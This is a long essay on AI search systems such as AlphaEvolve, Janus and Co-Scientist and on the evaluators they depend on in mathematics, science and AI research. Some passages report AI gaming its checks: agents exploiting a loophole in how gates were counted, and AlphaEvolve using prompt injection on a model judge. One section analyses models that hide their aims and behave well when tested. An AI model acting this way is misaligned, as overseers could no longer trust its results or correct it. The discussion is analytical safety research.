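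Inspection also guards against the opposite mistake of dismissing an unexpected result as a flaw. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and asked AlphaEvolve to rule out the rest. It couldn't rule out some pairs they had expected to fail. When they examined the polynomials it had used, they realised they had overlooked the effect of the problem's condition that the roots add up to zero. This led them to propose two new inequalities, both of which the mathematician Tang later proved.

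## Research problems without a cheap evaluator

AlphaEvolve's developers worked mostly on mathematics, computer science and the tuning of computer systems, because a program can usually score answers in those fields. Novikov and colleagues call the automatic evaluator both the system's key advantage and a limitation, since it rules out tasks that need manual experiments. Other kinds of research are ruled out for different reasons, including some that require only reasoning and a computer.

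### Theorems about all cases

FunSearch's 512 points prove that a cap set of that size exists in dimension 8. To prove that no larger one exists, a mathematician would have to rule out every set of 513 points. There are far too many to check one by one, so the proof would have to be a general argument. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a finished argument reliably, with little compute and no human judgment. It therefore meets most of the requirements for an evaluator, but it doesn't score partial progress, because it rejects an attempt that is one idea short of success just as it rejects nonsense.

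The number of unproved steps in a partial proof is a poor measure of progress. Lean lets people leave a step unproved and return to it later, so an evaluator could give higher scores to proofs with fewer of these gaps. But a proof can have only one gap and make no progress, if it states the whole theorem as an unproved lemma and then deduces the theorem from it. A useful score would have to weight each gap by how hard it is to fill, which nobody knows until someone has filled it.

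The cap set problem shows how suddenly this kind of progress can come. The whole space has 3^n points, a growth rate of 3, and for decades no upper bound on the size of cap sets had a lower rate. A celebrated result by Michael Bateman and Nets Katz only divided 3^n by slightly more than n, which leaves the rate at 3. In 2016, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt adapted a new algebraic method and lowered the rate to 2.756 in a proof a few pages long. An evaluator that scored proofs by growth rate would have given every earlier proof the same score, and small edits to the Bateman–Katz argument would probably never have led to the new one.

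AI can still find such proofs, as the results of late 2026 show. But a loop that learns by comparing scores can't learn from failed attempts if they all score zero.

### Physical experiments

Researchers can check some results, such as a proposed function for a protein, only by experiment. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, contrasts the protein example with a mathematical proof, which people can check against formal rules. To test the protein, biologists have to make it in a laboratory and try it in a living system. The experiment may produce a clear score, but it is too slow and expensive for a search that needs thousands of scores.

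James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that laboratory automation still covers only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

Expensive tests also weaken the case for using many shallow model calls instead of sustained reasoning. In the earlier example, a model whose proposals succeeded once in 50 tries needed 750 tests to make 15 improvements. Suppose an agent that studies each failure carefully succeeds once in five tries, so that it needs only 75. If a test costs ten cents, the agent saves $67.50, which may not pay for the extra reasoning. If a test costs $2,000, the agent saves $1.35 million, which justifies spending far more on reasoning before each test.

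### Evidence from a survey of scientists

If AI makes ideas easy to produce but tests stay expensive, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The scientists also reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average.

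These answers are consistent with a simple example. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten testable hypotheses a month and tests all of them. With AI, it comes up with 15 a month but can test only 11. After a year it has 48 untested hypotheses, and its rate of testing has risen by just 10%. If the share of hypotheses that turn out to be right stays the same, its rate of discovery also rises by just 10%. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise presents validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and funders.

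Checking also takes up part of the time that AI saves. Nearly nine in ten of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, Gamble points out that in physical fields checking is the same bottleneck as testing, because checking the model's output means doing the experiment.

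Chance can't explain the 16-point gap between 41% and 25%, because with 637 answers the margin of error on that difference is about six points. The bigger problem is that the scientists came from online panels, which Hall warns may contain too many frequent users of AI.

Even a perfect sample would leave the cause of the backlogs uncertain, because the survey had no comparison group of scientists without AI. Backlogs can also grow because funding falls or because people start writing down ideas they used to forget. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the untested hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. If most of the extra hypotheses are weak, doubling the number of experiments would produce few extra discoveries, and the main shortage would be of good judgment about what to test.

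Testing is probably a serious bottleneck in the physical sciences. Nearly a quarter of all respondents said their main constraint was physical experiments or data collection, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. But even in those fields, most respondents named something else.

### Answers that take years

Some tests are slow because the effect they measure takes years to appear. From about 1940 to 1971, doctors in the US prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic form of oestrogen, to pregnant women to try to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, doctors in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. A full test of the drug's safety in pregnancy would therefore have taken around 20 years, and 15 rounds of improvement at that speed would take 300 years.

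Rarity causes a separate problem in drug safety. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the trial needs about 30,000 patients, and one case would not show that the drug had caused it. A trial with more money can solve this problem by enrolling more patients at the same time, but it would still have to run for 20 years to observe an effect that takes 20 years to appear.

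A coherent agent does not have much of an advantage here either. It could choose better drugs to test, and it might notice an early warning that a search loop would miss, but it also has to wait for the results. Long delays limit automated research in general, so they are poor evidence that search needs to be replaced.

### New concepts and explanations

Mathematicians often value a definition more than the theorem it leads to. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis gives the example of his second-best result, by his own ranking, which is a theorem about Garside categories, a subject in abstract algebra. The proof takes only a few pages of ordinary group theory once the preliminaries are right. The preliminaries are even easier, since they consist of replacing the axioms in a dozen or so classical papers with slightly more general ones. Bessis writes that anyone who understands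 the aim is unlikely to run into serious difficulties.

The hard part was seeing that this change of axioms was worth making. Lean could check the resulting proofs, but it could not pick out the new axioms from the thousands of other generalisations that also lead to correct theorems. Mathematicians judge a concept by what they can later do with it, often in problems nobody had thought of when it was new. So an evaluator would depend on human judgment that takes years to form.

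An evaluator could instead reward definitions that make known proofs shorter, which might find some useful ideas. However, a definition made to fit one theorem can make its proof much shorter and be useless elsewhere, so the problem of untested cases remains. Testing definitions on other known theorems would help, but the most valuable concepts often open up questions outside the existing collection of theorems.

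Explanations in other sciences pose the same difficulty. A program can score how well an equation predicts a set of measurements, and language models are good at finding equations that score well. But whether an equation helps a physicist understand the system depends on what the physicist can predict or build with it next.

### Choosing what to work on

A laboratory with 200 plausible hypotheses and time for 20 experiments has to decide which ones to test. Codreanu told Gamble that AI should be able to help, perhaps with a scoring system that combines feasibility, novelty and expected value. The difficulty is deciding how much each should count.

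Suppose one hypothesis has an 80% chance of being right, would be worth one unit of scientific value if it were, and takes a month to test. Another has a 5% chance, would be worth 40 units, and takes four months. The expected value per month is 0.8 for the first and 0.05 × 40 / 4 = 0.5 for the second, so the safer hypothesis is the better choice. If the second would be worth 80 units, its expected value per month rises to 1.0 and it becomes the better choice. The decision depends on whether the second is worth 40 units or 80, which no experiment can measure in advance. Feasibility is much easier to estimate, so a scoring system could easily favour safe work. About half the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said that AI already encouraged safer projects in their own research.

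A small experiment suggests that the choice of question can limit an AI scientist even when everything else goes well. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), language models chose measurements and proposed equations for a controlled system with three variables. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered the true law in all ten trials in which it had measured at least three positions across the range of W. It had difficulty starting and sustaining the chain of hypotheses that would lead it to take those measurements.

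The paper attributes the failure to a combination of two sensible habits, preferring simple hypotheses and running experiments where competing hypotheses disagree. If all the equations under consideration leave out W, they all predict that changing W makes no difference, so looking for disagreements never provides a reason to vary it. The equations may still fit all the existing data perfectly and therefore score highly on fit. The paper recommends spreading early measurements across wide gaps in the data, even where no current hypothesis predicts anything unusual. The experiments used a toy system, and the AI models could not run code, but the same problem could affect any search that scores hypotheses only on data the search itself selected.

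Scientists seem to delegate the choice of what to investigate only in part. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics had sent to ChatGPT. When exploring a field, the academics often asked it to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked for help refining or evaluating it. What they chose to delegate may have more to do with habit and enjoyment than with what the model can do.

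### Whether a model has a hidden aim

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. One of its problems is to find out whether a model has a hidden aim that it pursues only when it expects nobody to notice. Researchers have no reliable way to establish this, even afterwards, for a model that developed its aims in ordinary training. This makes the problem poorly suited to search, even though tests of behaviour are automatic and inexpensive to run.

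Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Let a be the chance that a model without a hidden aim passes a test, and b the chance that a model with one passes. After a pass,

new odds of a hidden aim = old odds × b / a

Suppose the initial probability is 10% and a is 0.99. If only 5% of models with hidden aims would pass, the probability falls to about 0.6%. If such models recognise the test and behave well, b is also 0.99, and the probability stays at 10%. To measure b, researchers would need a set of models that they know have hidden aims. They can plant such aims deliberately, but aims that arise by accident may be harder to detect.

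Search could make matters worse. Suppose a search loop tries many training methods and keeps those whose models pass. If one method in 100 removes the hidden aim and three in 100 teach the model to conceal it better, all four pass, and three-quarters of the methods kept would be ones that improve concealment. By contrast, when the evaluator in a FunSearch-style problem is flawed, a person can usually see what went wrong by inspecting the winning program.

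Only some alignment research has results that are easy to score. Examples include whether a model refuses a list of dangerous requests and how much compute a monitoring system uses.

### Problems close to the boundary

Many problems in computer systems do have good evaluators. *Barbarians at the Gate* gives three criteria for problems that suit evolutionary search. The necessary change should be confined to a small part of the system, tests should rank designs reliably, and the tests should be quick and cheap to run. A rule that assigns jobs to machines usually meets all three. A protocol that keeps copies of a database consistent when machines fail would be a poor candidate, because a design can pass a million tests and still contain an error that appears only after an unusual sequence of failures.

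One of its successful cases concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised subnetworks called experts. Some experts get far more work than others, so software has to decide which ones to copy and which chips to put the copies on. OpenEvolve found a program that made this decision about five times as fast as the best earlier program and balanced the work about equally well. The evaluator could measure speed and balance by running each candidate on a recorded workload.

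Reformulating a problem can supply an evaluator it seemed to lack. The direct way to test a new rule for Google's data-centre scheduler is to install it and measure the share of resources wasted. If that share varied by two percentage points from week to week in one data centre for unrelated reasons, engineers would have to run each rule for about 65 weeks to detect a gain of 0.7 points at two standard errors. The simulator avoided this wait by testing every rule on the same past jobs, so weekly variation no longer hid the differences between rules.

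The same thing can happen in pure mathematics. The growth rate of cap sets concerns infinitely many dimensions, but FunSearch improved the lower bound on it by searching for finite admissible sets.

The search for new materials shows the opposite danger. A computer can estimate whether a crystal is stable by checking whether any mixture of other substances, with the same atoms in the same overall proportions, has lower energy. If none does, the crystal should not break down into them. The check is automatic, graded and fairly quick, so it looks like a good evaluator for discovering materials. In 2023, DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures and described them as a huge expansion of the stable materials known to humanity. According to Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, materials scientists who analysed the structures called them "mostly junk" and suggested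 that DeepMind's paper reported no new materials.

These critics may have been too harsh, and some of the structures may still prove useful. But a low calculated energy doesn't mean that a chemist can make the crystal or that it would be useful. Google could compare its simulator with real data centres within months, but nobody could test 2.2 million crystals that quickly, so the score could become a very poor measure of the goal before anyone found out.

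### How much of research lies outside

People disagree about whether problems without an evaluator are a shrinking share of research or most of what matters in it. The disagreement became public in mathematics in September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners declared that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. One of them, Terence Tao, had suggested problems for AlphaEvolve and, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

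The medallists fear that companies which treat famous problems as a benchmark will produce solutions without the understanding that used to come with them. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because people could not solve it without one. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the ideas, until ideally a student could learn them from a textbook. On this view, even a perfect evaluator for proofs measures only a stand-in for what mathematicians want, which resembles the earlier point about scores and real goals.

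The mathematician Henry Cohn makes a more practical argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He says that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they cannot ask for the answers they need and leave the reasons to someone else. If he is right, the part of research that evaluators don't score also determines whether the part they do score addresses a useful question.

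Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, takes nearly the opposite view in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand, and some accepted proofs run to thousands of pages, too much for any one person to absorb. Formally verified proofs from machines would give mathematicians more results to build on. If that is enough for progress, an evaluator for proofs covers much of mathematics, and the part it leaves out will matter less as machines improve.

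The second response is by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. In effect, the profession adopted a simple evaluator well before AI companies did. This is a fair criticism of the universities, but it also supports the medallists' claim that a simple score misses what matters.

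In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that mathematicians don't all share one goal. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others value understanding as a way to solve problems. Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, is closer to the second group. His research group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, but language models then learned to prove them without the group's help or insight into human reasoning.

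Part of this dispute is about what mathematics is for, which evidence can't settle. Cohn's claim is easier to test. FunSearch supports it somewhat, since most of the gain on the growth rate came after researchers had understood its programs. The proofs of 2026 are some evidence against it, because AI systems completed long arguments with much less human guidance. But in those cases people had already chosen the problems, often more than a century earlier, and thousands of mathematicians had agreed that they were important.

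Nguyen's argument also depends on Lean. Once Lean has checked every step of a proof, a mathematician can safely build on the theorem even if nobody understands it. A doctor has no such guarantee about an AI-designed drug and has to wait for the trial.

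## Ways to build an evaluator where none exists

People can sometimes build a missing evaluator, as Google did with a simulator for its data-centre scheduler. Some researchers search for a finite piece of a proof about infinitely many cases, or require agents to prove that a program works when nobody can test it. Others predict the results of expensive tests, or use language models to judge hypotheses that no program can score.

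### Lifting a finite structure into a general theorem

Some theorems about all cases depend on one finite object. If people have already proved that any object of a certain kind implies a theorem, and that a better object implies a stronger theorem, a search can look for better objects and leave the rest of the proof unchanged. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) call this lifting and use it in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. FunSearch's admissible sets worked in much the same way.

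Many optimisation problems are NP-hard, which means a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. For some, even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard. Proofs of this often use a gadget, a small pattern that translates a piece of a problem known to be hard into a piece of another problem.

A classic gadget starts from 3-SAT, where each condition involves up to three variables. It replaces each condition with ten shorter ones, which involve at most two variables each and share one extra variable. If the original condition holds, some value of the extra variable satisfies seven of the ten. If it doesn't, no value satisfies more than six. It is NP-hard to tell a 3-SAT list whose conditions can all hold from one where at most about seven-eighths can. After the translation, the shares of short conditions that can hold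 in these two cases are

7/10 = 0.7 and at most (7/8 × 7 + 1/8 × 6)/10 = 0.6875

An algorithm that always found an answer more than 0.6875/0.7, or about 98.2%, as good as the best one could tell the two cases apart, so guaranteeing an answer that good is also NP-hard. This result holds for lists of every length, although the gadget has only ten conditions. A better gadget would lower the 98.2% threshold.

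Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to find such gadgets. One was for MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. They started from a hard problem consisting of equations of the form x + y + z = b in arithmetic modulo 4, and the gadget is a small network that stands in for an equation. The researchers specified what the proof requires of a gadget, so the evaluator could score each network by the approximation limit it would imply. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 nodes, in which some links have 1,429 times the weight of others. This gadget lowered the limit from 0.9883 to 0.987.

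Scoring a 19-node gadget by brute force was slow because it meant checking all 4^19, or about 275 billion, ways to assign the nodes to four groups. So the researchers also had AlphaEvolve evolve a faster checker. They scored each version by how large a network it could handle in one second, and tested its answers on artificial examples. Some versions passed these tests but were still wrong. A language model that reviewed the code also missed some wrong versions, but human inspection suggested that the two checks together were enough. The final checker was 10,000 times as fast as brute force and took about a second to score a 19-node gadget, which implies that brute force would take nearly three hours.

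The theorem doesn't depend on the fast checker being correct, because the researchers verified the final gadget by brute force. A mistake in the fast checker could still have made the search discard a better gadget, and the brute-force check would not have revealed that.

For the travelling salesman problem, people had to do more work before the search could begin. The problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places, assuming here that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The earlier proof analysed its gadget together with everything around it, so the gadget couldn't be scored separately. Nagda and colleagues rewrote the proof so that the gadget's contribution depended on a few quantities that a program could compute. AlphaEvolve then found a gadget that adds 10 to a tour's length if the corresponding equation holds and at least 11 if it doesn't, compared with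 13 and 14 before. The difference is still one, but it is a larger share of the total, which strengthens the theorem.

They also studied large random networks in which every node has the same number of links. They wanted to know the lowest upper limit that a fast algorithm can guarantee on the share of links that cross a cut, which is a division of the network into two groups. Dmitriy Kunisky and Xifan Yu had conjectured that a single finite network can limit what any fast algorithm guarantees. That network must have an unusually large share of links crossing some cut, and it must be a Ramanujan graph, which passes a standard mathematical test of looking random. Finding the largest cut of a network takes exponential time, so the researchers made each candidate a network paired with one particular cut. The evaluator then only had to check that the network was a Ramanujan graph and count the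 links that crossed the cut. This allowed networks of up to 163 nodes, compared with 12 in the earlier work.

| Problem | Earlier hardness result | With AlphaEvolve | What known algorithms achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-4-CUT (lower is stronger) | 0.9883 | 0.987 | 0.857 |
| Travelling salesman (higher is stronger) | 117/116 | 111/110 | just under 1.5 |
| Largest cut, random networks with 4 links per node (higher is stronger) | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
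| Largest set of unlinked nodes, 3 links per node (higher is stronger) | 0.458 | 0.472 | 0.476 |
| Largest set of unlinked nodes, 4 links per node (higher is stronger) | 0.428 | 0.454 | 0.457 |

The last three rows assume that the conjecture is true. They are the most impressive because the hardness results nearly match the algorithms' guarantees. AlphaEvolve supplied the hardness results, and the researchers improved the guarantees by mathematical analysis. But for the travelling salesman problem, the gap between 1.009 and 1.5 is almost as wide as before.

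Lifting is limited by the proof in which the finite structure is used. For MAX-3-CUT, the version with three groups, AlphaEvolve's gadget gave 0.9649, but other researchers had already reached a stronger result, 0.941, with a different kind of proof. AlphaEvolve can also fail when the target is finite and quick to check, as it did with Hadamard matrices. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. At the time, 668 was the smallest size for which mathematicians expected one to exist but had not found it. AlphaEvolve failed to find one of that size, or one of size 428, for which a solution was publicly available. The obstacle was probably the search itself, since the checking was easy.

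### Proving programs that nobody can test

Quantum algorithms have no fast evaluator, because the computers they are meant for don't exist yet. To simulate n qubits, the quantum version of bits, an ordinary computer generally must track 2^n numbers, and useful programs may need thousands of qubits. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof in Lean instead of a test run.

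Researchers first write a specification, a Lean file that defines what the program must do and how to calculate its cost. A nuclear fusion simulation, for example, must reproduce the particles' motion to within a stated error from every starting state that physics allows. The file has gaps for the program, its cost and proofs that both are correct, which teams of agents using Google's Gemini 4 fill in. A separate verifier checks each submission in a clean environment. It confirms that the agents have not altered the theorems or definitions or added assumptions, and that they have proved the cost they report.

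Although Lean only accepts or rejects proofs, this search has a graded score, because the agents can start from a working program and the resources used by every program that Lean accepts can be measured. For most of the problems, the measure is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are especially resource-intensive operations on error-corrected quantum computers. The search can therefore move from one correct program to another that uses slightly fewer resources, much as AlphaEvolve did with matrix multiplication.

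| Problem | Baseline cost | Best verified cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine function | over 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | over 290 times |
| Fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
| Light-driven chemistry | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.22 times |
| Drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.49 times |

The arcsine result is weaker evidence for the value of formal verification than the other three. Some arcsine circuits use only a restricted set of gates, and an ordinary computer can test these circuits in seconds. The agents searched among them first and reached 4,152 T gates on 100 qubits, already a 260-fold reduction from the baseline. With Lean, they could then use other gates, which reduced the count by a further 11%, to 3,698.

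The fusion program is better evidence, because nobody could have tested it. It simulates a fast helium nucleus passing through hydrogen with 218 electrons and 216 protons. The baseline repeats a basic step many times, and the number of steps depends on how strong the forces between particles could be in any state the qubits can represent, including impossible ones. The agents' program calculates these forces on a grid of positions. At most two electrons can occupy the same grid point, so the program can ignore much of what made the baseline slow. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates, and it uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. Together these changes give

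12.8 / 1.42 × 5,650 / 4,338 ≈ 11.7

which matches the reported 11.8 apart from rounding.

The comparisons look fair. For the enzyme, the researchers first used other people's recent improvements to cut the published resource estimate by about half, then measured the agents' gain from that lower figure. But the three simulations still need far more resources than the first error-corrected machines will probably have.

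Teams shared verified programs and notes on failures through a wiki, and met every four hours in an online forum to discuss unproved ideas, so the search did not consist of short calls without memory. Once both channels were open, 61% of the improvement came from ideas within a team, 24% from the forum and 15% from the wiki, averaged over the three simulations. In one case, a note proving that a shortcut must fail stopped two other teams from pursuing it. The verifier made this sharing safe because a team could build on another's program without reading the proof.

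Lean can't check whether a specification matches what its writers meant, so researchers still have to. In this project, the agents found loopholes. Some lowered their score without improving the program by exploiting how the specification counted Toffoli gates, another kind of operation. The verifier accepts such a result because the proof is valid, so researchers and agents had to notice the problem and revise the specification.

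*Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), a similar framework in which agents proved nine quantum algorithms, also relies on people for this review. They have to check the problem statement and the list of operations that a program may treat as basic. If a powerful operation on that list didn't count toward a program's measured resource use, the program with the lowest measured use would do all its work with that operation. Reviewing a specification is still much easier than reviewing every proof, and people need to do it only once per version.

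A specification can also be too strict. To match the baseline, the one for light-driven chemistry required correct answers even for starting states that can't occur in nature, so the agents couldn't use the kind of shortcut that had helped with fusion.

### Predicting the result of an expensive test

Battery research has a clear score, but testing how a fast-charging method affects a real battery takes about four days, even when researchers stop early and predict the battery's lifetime. A simulation of a large data-centre network can take 11 to 27 hours. By comparison, a computer can check AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme in less than a thousandth of a second.

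A surrogate evaluator is a quick, approximate score used in place of a test like this. A search may exploit its errors. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this with a fluorescent protein. They trained a surrogate on variants close to the natural protein and ran a search to maximise its predictions. As the search moved further from the natural protein, the predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

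Their system, Janus, changes the surrogates as the search proceeds. It works in a cycle:

1. A language model writes several surrogates as short programs, using what it knows about the subject. A surrogate for batteries might include equations for temperature and wear.
2. Janus fits the adjustable numbers in each surrogate to the real test results so far. It favours surrogates that put the best candidates at the top, even if their other predictions are poor.
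3. The model proposes new candidates, and the surrogates score them. These candidates wait in a queue and can't yet influence the search.
4. Janus sends a few of them for a real test. It prefers those with high predicted scores, but also gives credit for uncertainty and for being unlike earlier candidates.
5. Only candidates that pass the real test join the population from which the model works. The results also update the surrogates.

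Janus keeps a separate record for each surrogate in each region of the search, because a formula that works for slow charging may fail for fast charging. The surrogate's credit in a region is

(1 − a) × general score + a × record in that region, where a = n / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of its recommendations there that have had a real test, and κ sets how quickly the local record gains weight as n grows. If κ is 5, the two parts count equally after five tests. Janus also sends some candidates for testing without ranking them, in case all the surrogates misjudge the same candidates.

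Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a simpler search that used only real tests. The table shows how many tests each needed to reach 99% of the simpler search's final improvement.

| Task | Real tests only | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 |
| Separating two colours of light | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
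| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The saving averaged 59.1% and ranged from 17% to 83%. Janus also finished with a better result on all five tasks. The surrogates improved during the search. On the battery task, their score for ranking the top three of 40 new candidates rose from 0.69 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

The comparison used three runs per task, and the "real" tests were simulations. The battery score, for example, came from a computer model and a formula that estimates lifetime. The results therefore show that Janus can predict the output of a slower program, which is probably easier than predicting laboratory results. If the same saving held for physical batteries, testing one at a time for four days each would take 128 days instead of 328. That saving would be valuable, but testing would still be slow. Janus also needs real results to calibrate its surrogates, so it can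 do little to help evaluate a drug whose side effects appear after 20 years.

Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens per real test as the simpler search, but this hardly matters when a test takes days. The quality of the language model matters more. With an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Janus did worse than the simpler search on average over the battery run, although it was ahead at the end.

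### Letting language models judge

Liu and colleagues also tried having a language model score programs directly, by showing it up to 50 earlier programs with their results. This did worse than Janus on all five tasks when averaged over the whole search, and used about eight times as many tokens. Where real results exist, it seems better to have the model write a surrogate that can be corrected using those results.

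For a new biological hypothesis, there may be no results to learn from, so Google's AI Co-Scientist runs an evolutionary search with language models as judges in place of the evaluator. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes one agent that proposes hypotheses from the scientific literature and another that reviews them for correctness and novelty. A third runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs and holding simulated debates about them. Another agent then refines and combines the winners, and the new versions enter the tournament.

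The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the usual formula, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. After each comparison the winner gains points and the loser drops some, with larger changes for surprising results. A judge therefore never has to say how good a hypothesis is, only which of two is better.

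Repeated comparisons can correct a judge's random mistakes but not its consistent biases. Suppose a judge picks the better of two hypotheses 60% of the time and its errors are independent. A majority of 101 comparisons would then be right about 98% of the time. But if the judge prefers ideas that resemble published work, it will make the same mistake in every comparison, and more comparisons will make the ranking look more certain without making it more accurate. Co-Scientist uses most of its computation to check claims against papers and databases. That should remove many factual errors, but it helps least when a hypothesis goes beyond published work.

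A search can also manipulate a judge. Nagda and colleagues mention a logic puzzle where a language model checked the answer and AlphaEvolve succeeded through prompt injection, text that the model mistook for instructions.

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, report that the system helped to find existing drugs, and drug combinations, that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Experiments on cells outside the body supported these suggestions. The team also used the system to look for new drug targets and to explain how microbes become resistant to drugs. In automated evaluations, its hypotheses kept improving as it used more computation, although these evaluations may reward the same qualities as the tournament.

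The leukaemia results show that the system can produce good hypotheses, but they are weak evidence that it ranks them well. Suppose six of the 20 highest-ranked drugs work in cells. If only one of 20 low-ranked drugs works, the ranking is very useful. If five do, the ranking adds almost nothing, and the successes are mostly due to how the list was produced. A proper test would therefore include low-ranked hypotheses too. People also influence the outcome. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and a similar system, Robin, both emphasise that a scientist would always be involved. It is still unclear how well Co-Scientist's ranking predicts laboratory success.

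### What each method saves and what can go wrong

| Method | What it saves | New error it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Scoring unfinished proofs about infinitely many cases | A mistake in the surrounding proof undermines every result that uses it |
| Formal verification | Test runs on computers that don't exist | The specification may not describe the intended problem |
| Surrogate evaluators | More than half of the expensive tests, in Janus's trials | Good candidates with low predicted scores may never get a real test |
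| Language models as judges | Experts' time spent sorting hypotheses | Persuasive but wrong ideas may rank above better ones |

Lifting and formal verification are much safer than the other two methods because their remaining errors are in a fixed text that people can read. But they need more preparation. Someone had to break the travelling salesman proof into parts and write the specification for the fusion program, and both tasks required a good understanding of the whole problem.

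Surrogates and judges need less preparation, but candidates still need a real test for the final decision. Janus requires a candidate to pass this test before it can influence later ones. In Co-Scientist's tournament, however, a hypothesis can produce many descendants before anyone tests it. If the judge is wrong about the first hypothesis, the laboratory may receive many similarly mistaken ones.

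## AI research as a test case

Having evaluators that take little time and compute matters more in AI research than in any other field, because better models would improve the search loops that helped produce them. These loops could speed up AI progress if a program can score most of the work that goes into a better model. If it can score only a small part, people or coherent agents will have to do the rest, and their speed will limit overall progress.

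Nobody has measured that share, but Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) offer a rough guide in *When AI Builds AI*, based on a July 2025 workshop with AI company staff, academics and government officials. They rank the tasks of AI research by how hard they look to automate, from engineering, the easiest, through running experiments and coming up with ideas to setting strategy. They knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for experiments and none for ideas or strategy. A benchmark needs some way to score answers, so evaluators are probably also scarcer for the harder tasks.

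| Kind of work | How to score it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code on AI chips | Time it and check its output | Each piece of code is a small part of training |
| Simplifying chip circuits | Check that the circuit still works, then estimate its area and power | Later design software may find the same saving |
| Changing how models train | Train a small model and measure its errors | The gain may not hold for large models |
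| Training a leading model | Train it and test it | Too expensive to repeat for many ideas |
| Choosing directions, judging safety | No agreed score | People disagree about what counts as success |

### Faster code for AI chips

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a specialised chip. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule made one of Google's kernels 23% faster on average, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because training spends most of its time on other things. If the kernel takes up a share f of training time and nothing else changes, the share of time saved is

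f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19f

A saving of 1% implies that the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time, so even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%.

The saving was still worth having, because 1% of a $100 million training run is $1 million, and the same rule can serve many runs. Novikov and colleagues also point out that Gemini, through AlphaEvolve, had sped up its own training. But this is a very weak form of self-improvement. A 100-day run would finish one day earlier. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, and most of them would have to come from other parts of training.

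AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each word to the others in its input. The kernel was part of a model that Google runs for users on graphics chips. It became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs became 15% faster. Again, the overall benefit depends on how much of its running time the model spends on attention. If attention took 30% of the running time, the 32% speed-up would reduce the total by about 7%.

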